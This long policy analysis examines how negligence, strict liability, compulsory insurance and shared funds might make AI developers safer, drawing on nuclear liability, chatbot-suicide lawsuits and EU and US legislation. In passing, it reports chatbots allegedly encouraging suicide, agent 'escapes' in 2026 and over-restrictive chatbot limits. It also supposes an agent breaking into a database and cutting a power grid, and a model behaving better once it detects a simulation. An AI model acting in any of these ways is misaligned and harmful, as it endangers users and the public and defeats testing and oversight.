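Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how far negligence law reaches, and their disagreement matters most for the decision to release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. On this view, a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken in those cases, so negligence law "has no purchase".

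Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have kept its product off the market, just as the seller of a drug too harmful for anyone to use could have. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide whether the defendant did something that a reasonably careful person would not have done. The instructions don't include the distinction economists draw between taking too little care and doing too much of something. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that told a jury it had been unable to reduce the danger would risk punitive damages, because it had released the model anyway.

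This seems right for a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. It is less certain for a model that has contributed to one disaster but that millions of people find useful. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes keep such claims from a jury because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms and other branches of government. A judge might well decide that Congress, rather than a jury, should determine whether a whole class of models is too dangerous to sell.

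His view of release also weakens his argument about insolvency, which depends on a careful company being able to expect to owe nothing. If a jury can hold the company liable for the release itself, no amount of testing guarantees that. Courts could restore the advantage of being careful by making clear in advance which precautions make a release acceptable, but they would then be doing much of a regulator's work.

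A legislature could settle the dispute by statute. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. This would make it easier for plaintiffs to win a case after a catastrophe, but it would not change how much the developer could pay.

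### When insurers would make developers safer

Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay in advance for losses beyond its assets. Suppose the developer with $5 billion had to carry $50 billion of cover, and its insurer could judge the risk accurately. Advanced safety would cut its premium by $250 million and comprehensive safety by another $200 million, so both would be worth buying. If the insurer couldn't distinguish between levels of safety, the developer would stop at basic safety and would also have less reason to prevent smaller accidents.

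Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs this loss of incentive. He thinks monitoring could outweigh it for catastrophes at frontier developers, because many other pressures lead them to take too little care. They are racing for market share, their rivals can copy their safety research, and young companies with confident founders tend to underestimate rare dangers. One company's accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation.

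He doesn't expect the market to provide such insurance by itself. Under the mandate he proposes, developers would ideally buy it from a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A single insurer would not lose business to a competitor that asked fewer questions. The law would bar developers from relying on an insurer owned solely by the company it covers, since the risk would then stay with that company. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, because it would give the insurer, a more cautious party, a say in each release. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

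Insurers would have to be willing to take on the risk. Consider an insurer with 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, about ten will claim each year, and the insurer will pay close to $100 million. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and its flaws hit them together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) opposes this kind of strict liability for AI financial advice because a market crash hits every customer at once.

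Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. These changes mainly affect businesses that use AI, and specialist insurers sell separate cover, so they don't prove that AI is uninsurable.

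The insurance available is still small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. According to press reports in October 2025, OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter said the real figure was lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.15% of a $200 billion disaster.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that wider strict liability could also make insurance more expensive for the people it is meant to protect. A patient's health insurance may already cover an injury. If the developer's insurer covers it as well, customers pay for that coverage twice, through premiums and higher prices. Strict liability would leave them worse off if, for example, it prevented $20 million of injuries a year but added $50 million to the cost of insurance.

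This is a good argument about common injuries, such as those from bad medical advice. It is weaker for catastrophes, because cutting the probability of a $200 billion disaster by half a percentage point prevents $1 billion in expected losses, and the victims' own insurers might be unable to pay.

### What nuclear power did about the same problem

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear plants and set out who would pay after a ruinous accident. Manufacturers and power companies were unwilling to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers offered only $60 million of cover.

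Today each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's roughly 95 commercial reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, but they don't have to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year. The total comes to about $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides how to deal with any remaining costs. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

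The Act's effect on safety is hard to determine because all commercial reactors have operated under both the Act and federal safety regulation, leaving no American reactors with uncapped liability for comparison. Owners have a reason to watch one another, since a company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for another company's accident. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. But insurers paid only about $71 million over that accident, and owners have never had to contribute to the shared fund. Fear of tougher regulation and public hostility may have influenced the industry more than liability did.

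Japan's nuclear operators are strictly liable for damages, with no cap. In 2008 Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it ordered further study instead of building defences. The 2011 disaster led to more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, which Tepco could pay only with government support. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the accident. One disaster can't show what Tepco would have done under a different rule, but it fits the prediction that liability far beyond a company's means does little to make it more careful.

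The cap probably helped the first American reactors get built, but it seems to have mattered less later. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that it was worth about $600,000 a year for each reactor, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Orders for new reactors collapsed in the 1970s even though the cap was in force, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

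AI developers don't seem to need similar encouragement. Ramakrishnan reports that leading AI companies and their partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of models, with no cap on their liability. A cap could also weaken the richest developers' current safety incentives. In the earlier example, strict liability leads a developer with more than $37.5 billion to choose comprehensive safety. If the law limited its liability to $16 billion, the same developer would choose only advanced safety.

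Kierans and colleagues propose capping liability as a reward for developers that adopt rigorous safety practices certified by a federal body. Weil objects that a cap makes no sense for AI models because regulators can't make them safe the way they can nuclear plants, and that developers should therefore bear as much of the risk as possible. Kierans and colleagues' proposal would work only if certification required more than developers would have done without the cap.

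*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, draws a different lesson from nuclear power. It suggests that developers bear more of the liability as models become more autonomous, because the businesses using the models can then do less to prevent harm.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would extend the idea of a shared fund to AI without capping liability for the company at fault. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which state guaranty funds cover claims after an insurer fails.

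Suppose the developer with $5 billion has five rivals that could together pay another $95 billion. The developer still can't lose more than $5 billion, so its own calculation doesn't change. But its rivals' expected payments are $475 million higher if it stops at basic safety than if it adopts advanced safety, so they would gain even if they paid the extra $40 million for advanced safety themselves. Friedman expects rivals to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on minimum practices and allowing outside audits, and he would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

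This could work if developers can see how careful their rivals are and can influence it. They may know more than a regulator would, since they build similar models and hire from one another. But they guard their methods closely. After a disaster, six companies instead of one would have a reason to deny that AI had caused it.

Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each company is, using a formula that might include computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures are easy to check, but a developer doesn't lower any of them by testing more carefully. A large, cautious company could therefore pay more than a small, reckless one. A better formula would need to include the results of safety audits.

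Even the pooled money would pay for only half of a $200 billion disaster. When a reader suggested joint liability, Weil replied that adding defendants raises the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten. Sharing the cost would help most with disasters slightly too big for one company, and very little with one on the scale of a pandemic.

### Evidence about disasters that have not happened

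A long period without a catastrophe would not prove that any of these rules worked. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. If a new rule cuts the risk to 0.5%, that chance rises only to about 95%. Researchers would need centuries of data to tell the two levels of risk apart.

Researchers could learn more from what developers do in the meantime. If a state made developers strictly liable for catastrophes, those with enough money to pay damages should increase their work on catastrophic risks more than those that would go bankrupt either way. If the poorer developers increased it just as much, reputation or the founders' own fears would seem to matter more than damages. With so few frontier developers, the comparison could only be suggestive, and researchers would have to separate work on catastrophic risks from safety measures aimed at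 everyday complaints.

Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk. Suppose an insurer charged $100 million for $10 billion of cover, but $60 million if the developer accepted outside audits. The insurer would be betting its own money that audits substantially reduce the risk. Part of any premium covers costs, profit and the insurer's uncertainty, so changes in price would be better evidence about risk than the price itself. Prices would reveal little about the risk if the insurer expected the government to rescue it after a disaster.

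Near misses offer the most direct evidence. Since 1979, American nuclear regulators have studied incidents at reactors to estimate how close each came to a serious accident. When a pump fails, for example, they calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They can do this because engineers understand how the parts of a reactor work together, which is not yet true of a large AI model.

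Investigators could instead replay an AI incident many times in a simulation. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's database, and in 20 out of 10,000 replays it then shuts down a power grid. This would suggest the incident had about a 0.2% chance of becoming a disaster, which is the sort of figure Weil's juries would need. The estimate would be too low if the model detected the simulation and behaved better than it would in reality.

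The same replays could test whether a precaution prevents both small and large harms. If a new safeguard reduced replays with any break-in from 4,000 to 1,000 and replays ending in a power cut from 20 to 5, punitive damages for near misses would reward precautions that also prevent the large harm. If break-ins fell but power cuts stayed at 20, the developer would face fewer lawsuits while the danger to the public remained the same.

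## What AI lawsuits and laws have shown so far

No court has yet heard a case about an AI catastrophe, but since 2024 families and state governments have sued AI companies over smaller-scale harms, including suicides that they blame on chatbots. These suits give the first direct evidence of how AI companies respond to liability. The companies have added safeguards, as Weil would expect, and the largest have kept spending and releasing models. But journalists, regulators and legislators were also pressuring them at the same time, and most of the suits are unresolved.

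### Garcia and the question of suppliers

In October 2024, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with fictional characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

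Goldman explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its features, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in a conversation. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google substantially helped build it into the app. Similarly, under American law, a supplier of implant materials loses its protection if it helps design the implant.

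Goldman, a law professor, calls the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He reads it as suggesting that any developer whose model is used in someone else's product could be strictly liable for the harm that product causes. Developers might then stop letting other companies build on their models, as Ball and a16z fear. The defendants' lawyers had also warned of a "chilling effect", according to the Free Speech Center.

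Goldman's reading seems too broad, because the two companies' ties, as described in Garcia, were unusually close. Character.AI's founders had worked on the technology at Google, which rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. An ordinary start-up that pays the advertised price for a model has no such history with its supplier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still sell other companies access to their models, so the withdrawal Goldman feared has not happened on a large scale. This is only weak evidence against the chilling effect, since no higher court endorsed the ruling.

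Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with several families, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other developers therefore learned that such a suit can survive a motion to dismiss, but they didn't learn what losing one would cost, so they still have to guess H in the earlier formula.

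### Raine and the cases that followed

The Raine family's suit against OpenAI has moved slowly. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam Raine, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT was not to blame. Its lawyers said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). They also argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had broken the terms of service.

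On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the suit with 11 others from around California. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) put all 12 cases on hold until a single judge took charge of them. OpenAI had supported the combination and the Raines had opposed it. By August Judge Ethan Schulman had the cases and was approving a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who were also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

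The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would keep product liability law out of the cases. So fifteen months after the Raines sued, developers still didn't know which rules they would have to meet. Seven years no longer seems a pessimistic guess for the whole group, though a single case could settle at any time.

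One of the 33 suits concerns a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and the plaintiffs say ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The suit over her death is in the California group, while his estate is suing in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the estate's case while the California case went ahead, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI must therefore defend two suits over the same events. A company of its size can afford this, but the legal costs would matter to a start-up even if it won both suits.

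### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. The states' examples include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also object to the collection of children's data.

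States can sue over harm that is spread too thinly for any one victim to sue. If bad tax advice costs a million people $20 each, none of them will hire a lawyer, but an attorney general can seek penalties for all of them. The older studies did not cover this kind of harm. But a company can avoid liability for false safety claims by promising less, without changing its model. Nine state courts may also rule differently from one another, and unpredictable courts were one of the conditions under which Galasso and Luo expected liability to reduce innovation.

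The states rely partly on what OpenAI has admitted about its own agents, including the escape of July 2026. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. The use of OpenAI's own reports as evidence against it gives some support to Ramakrishnan's fear about disclosure. The support is weak because OpenAI did make the disclosures. Showing that the suits deterred disclosure would take evidence that companies reported less after October 2026.

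### What the companies changed, and why

Both companies changed their products while the suits were under way. The table sets the main changes beside the other pressures on the companies.

| Date | Change | Pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces crisis messages and tighter limits for minors | Garcia's suit and the press coverage of it |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI publishes plans for better crisis responses and parental controls | The Raines' suit, on the same day |
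| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| October 2025 | Character.AI says it will ban under-18s from open-ended chats | More suits, the FTC inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots and a Senate bill to keep minors off them |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages, to give teenagers stricter settings | More suits, and the California law taking effect |
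| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | More suits, but also newer models that most users preferred |
| April 2026 | OpenAI keeps an alleged stalker's account locked | A court order |

The last row is the only one in which a lawsuit clearly forced the company to act. A woman said that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would use it to plan threats. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing about three weeks later. But OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the order affected only one user.

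The dates in the other rows can be misleading. OpenAI announced parental controls within hours of the Raines' suit, too soon to have designed them in response, so the suit probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision to build them. OpenAI launched the controls about five weeks later. This speed supports the earlier argument that device makers' long delays would not carry over to AI.

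Publicity alone can have a similar effect. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks Meta said it was training them to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. No family's suit over a chatbot death had prompted the change. But Meta was already fighting many suits over its social media products, so this case doesn't show how a company behaves without legal pressure.

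Lawsuits can generate publicity, so it may be a mistake to treat the two as alternatives. Newspapers could describe Adam Raine's conversations in detail because his parents put them in a public complaint. AI has no public database of injuries like the FDA's, so a lawsuit may be the first detailed record of an injury. This favours Sharkey's view that suits bring risks into the open. A study that attributed the whole effect to press coverage would miss the lawsuit's role in producing that coverage.

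The new California law also lets injured users sue the makers of companion chatbots. When Character.AI announced its ban, it therefore faced suits under the old law, a regulator's inquiry and the prospect of suits under the new law. The ban fits Weil's prediction of safer products, but we can't tell from these events how much of the decision was due to liability.

### Safer products or less useful ones?

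Character.AI's ban also fits Ball's prediction that companies will withdraw useful products. Its chief executive said that fewer than a tenth of its users reported being under 18, so the company could remove much of its legal risk while losing little business. DuPont made a similar calculation when it stopped selling plastic for permanent implants. Nolan reports that lawyers for the families worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become dependent on the chatbots. Withdrawing a product to reduce legal risk may therefore harm some of its current users.

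The company stayed in the teenage market but replaced open-ended chats with interactive stories, much as device makers moved some of their effort to other orthopedic products. Nobody has measured how much good the open-ended chats did teenagers, so it is unclear whether they lost anything of value.

OpenAI's experience also offers some support for Ball. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health. He admitted that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and said that OpenAI would relax the limits now that it had better tools. If his account is right, the restrictions were partly a temporary substitute for safeguards that could tell vulnerable users from others. A temporary restriction is better than Ball feared, but adults still had a more limited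 product for several months.

It is unclear how much safer the chatbots became. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of suicidal planning in their conversations. It said a recent update had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by at least 65%. But better answers don't always prevent deaths, and the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of safety because publicity brings in new plaintiffs. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after most of the changes in the table. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation. If he is right, the safeguards failed in this case, but we can't tell from one case how often they worked.

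### Why record spending does not settle the matter

The suits have had no visible effect on the leading developers' growth. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and at $500 billion that October, less than two months after the Raines sued. The company released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and began rolling out a new system of autonomous agents in October 2026. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI data centres, up from roughly $250 billion in 2024.

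This is what the simple model predicts for a very profitable project. Suppose each of the 33 coordinated suits cost OpenAI $100 million, far more than most wrongful death cases cost. The total would be $3.3 billion, less than 1% of investors' valuation of the company in October 2025. A start-up worth $1 billion would lose a tenth of its value to one such suit. These figures are good evidence that today's suits do not threaten the richest developers, but very little evidence about other developers.

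Total research spending can rise even as start-ups close. Suppose the leading developers spend $100 billion on research and 500 start-ups spend $2 million each. If fear of lawsuits closes 200 of the start-ups, their spending falls by $400 million. If the leading developers increase theirs by 1%, they add $1 billion, and total spending rises by $600 million.

The leading developers might also have spent even more, or spent differently, without the suits. A company that drops a companion feature will probably move its engineers to other work, so the change won't appear in its budget. If AI follows the pattern of the device makers, companies will develop fewer new features for emotional support, but not fewer new models.

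There has also been very little litigation so far. In Galasso and Luo's study, the device makers that patients sued faced more than 13,000 suits each on average. OpenAI faces 33 in the California group, plus the states' suits and some others. It has kept up a steady pace of releases despite these few dozen cases, but that is weak evidence about what thousands would do.

It is hard to tell whether a small company closed because of lawsuits. Woebot, which made a well-known therapy chatbot, shut its app in June 2025, and its founder mainly blamed the cost of getting FDA approval. Others may close because they can't find insurance now that some insurers exclude AI, or because their customers have switched to a free chatbot. There is also no record of the start-ups that matter most for a16z's argument, which are those that never opened.

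There doesn't yet seem to be a large study of how liability affects innovation by AI companies. Of the nearest substitutes, the device studies measure both liability and innovation, but in another industry. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues concerns AI, but it measured the behavior of jurors, not companies. Studies of European privacy law cover many digital companies, but most of the costs they measure come from complying with rules rather than from liability.

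### Europe's withdrawn directive

Changes in the law could provide better evidence if they affect some companies and not others. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume that a company's fault caused the harm if the company had broken certain duties under the EU's AI Act. France said the proposal might do more harm than good, and the Czech government pointed out that no court cases showed a need for it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it wanted simpler rules.

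Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, argues that the withdrawal will hurt European start-ups. Without common rules, a company that wants to sell across the EU must deal with up to 27 national systems for claims such as discrimination or invasion of privacy. A large American company can spread the legal costs over far more sales. Nannini agrees with a16z that legal complexity favours big companies but, unlike a16z, thinks a clear common liability rule would encourage innovation, because companies would know their risks and customers would trust their products.

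The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nannini cites an estimate that European privacy law cut companies' profits by 8.1% on average and small companies' profits by 8.5%, which is a small difference. He also says Viscusi and Moore found that liability "at optimal levels" raised research intensity by 15%, but that was the effect at average levels, which nobody has shown to be optimal.

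The 27 national systems already existed before the proposal was withdrawn. The proposal would have set only a minimum standard, so countries could have kept rules more generous to victims. It might have reduced the differences between national rules without ending the need for local lawyers.

The withdrawal is weak evidence mainly because the directive never took effect. When the Commission gave it up, companies' expectations changed but their legal duties did not. The investment gap between Europe and America can't settle the argument either, because it was already wide two years earlier. Nannini reports that private AI investment in 2023 was about $67 billion in the United States and $8 billion in Europe. The episode therefore gives almost no support to any of the three views.

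### American bills

California's AI safety law of September 2025 also provides little evidence of how liability affects innovation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators traded away liability provisions and weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Companies lobby against rules they expect to cost them money, so the lobbying is a small sign that they take the threat of liability seriously. It doesn't show whether liability would have led them to make safer models or fewer models.

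In Washington, the Trump administration has preferred to rely on existing law. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that it would work better than new rules, Eastland reports. Legal experts told her that few precedents settle who pays when an agent causes damage, or how careful a developer has to be. Members of Congress have proposed several answers:

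- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under criminal as well as civil law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Its sponsors share Weil's expectation that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks.
- The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
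- The SAFE AI Act, also a draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
- Three leading senators were discussing a duty for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their bill would also override state AI laws.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, so they are evidence of what legislators believe, not how companies behave. Their effects would also be hard to study if they passed. A federal law applies in every state at once, leaving no unaffected state for comparison, and one that overrode state laws would remove the existing differences between states. The senators' duty would apply only to the most advanced models, and Reuters named three American companies that have them, too few for a large-sample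 study.

The Hawley and Murphy bill would be easier to study because it targets one kind of harm. Researchers could compare agents that can run code on other people's systems with chatbots that only answer questions. They would have to account for the restrictions developers were already placing on their agents after the escapes of 2026.

### How to study Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give researchers a better opportunity. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI. If a defect injures someone, damages a consumer's property or destroys personal data, the company must pay even if it was careful. The directive also has rules on disclosing evidence and presuming a defect, so it does part of what the withdrawn proposal would have done. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so researchers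 could compare products that risk only those losses with similar products that risk the harms it covers.

The treatment group would be European start-ups whose AI products could cause a physical injury through bad advice, such as assistants for home repairs or cooking. The comparison group would be European start-ups whose products' mistakes could cost users only money, such as assistants for invoices or household budgets. The treatment group would leave out health products because they also face medical regulation and stricter duties under the AI Act, and a fall in their numbers could easily come from those rules.

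Other things, such as a new model that is particularly good with numbers, might affect repair assistants and budgeting assistants differently. Researchers could allow for this by making the same comparison among start-ups that sell only in the United States. The figures in this table are invented.

| New products launched | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, mistakes can injure | 100 | 80 | −20% |
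| EU, mistakes cost only money | 100 | 95 | −5% |
| US, mistakes can injure | 200 | 190 | −5% |
| US, mistakes cost only money | 200 | 200 | 0% |

In Europe, launches of the riskier products fell by 15 percentage points more than launches of the others. In America the gap was 5 points, which the European rules can't have caused. Subtracting it from the European gap gives the directive's estimated effect, a fall of 10 points.

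Weil, like Ball, expects liability to stop some products, so researchers should measure safety as well as launches to distinguish the two views. They could ask every product the same few hundred questions each month and have experts count the dangerous answers. If Weil is right, the products still on sale should become safer, and those that companies withdraw should be the ones that had given the most dangerous answers. If a16z is right, careful start-ups should leave the market as often as careless ones. If start-ups ignore losses they can't pay, those with the fewest assets should hardly change.

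Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and some usually miss such deadlines. A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country has done this, so late countries could serve as a further comparison. The difference would be small for products sold across the whole EU, because the companies selling them would have to meet the new rules in some countries anyway. The comparison would work best for start-ups that sell in one country and one language.

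Some companies may hurry to release products before the deadline, which would raise the launch rate for the year before and exaggerate the fall afterwards. Leaving out the last few months before the deadline would help. The sample must also be large. With 1,000 start-ups in each of two groups, of which about 20% launch something in a year, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A fall from 20% to 18%, which is a loss of one new product in ten, could easily be due to chance.

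The safety tests need to be run before the results on launches are in, because many start-ups run on models that their developers will replace within a year or two. After that, nobody outside the developers will be able to measure how often the old versions gave dangerous advice.
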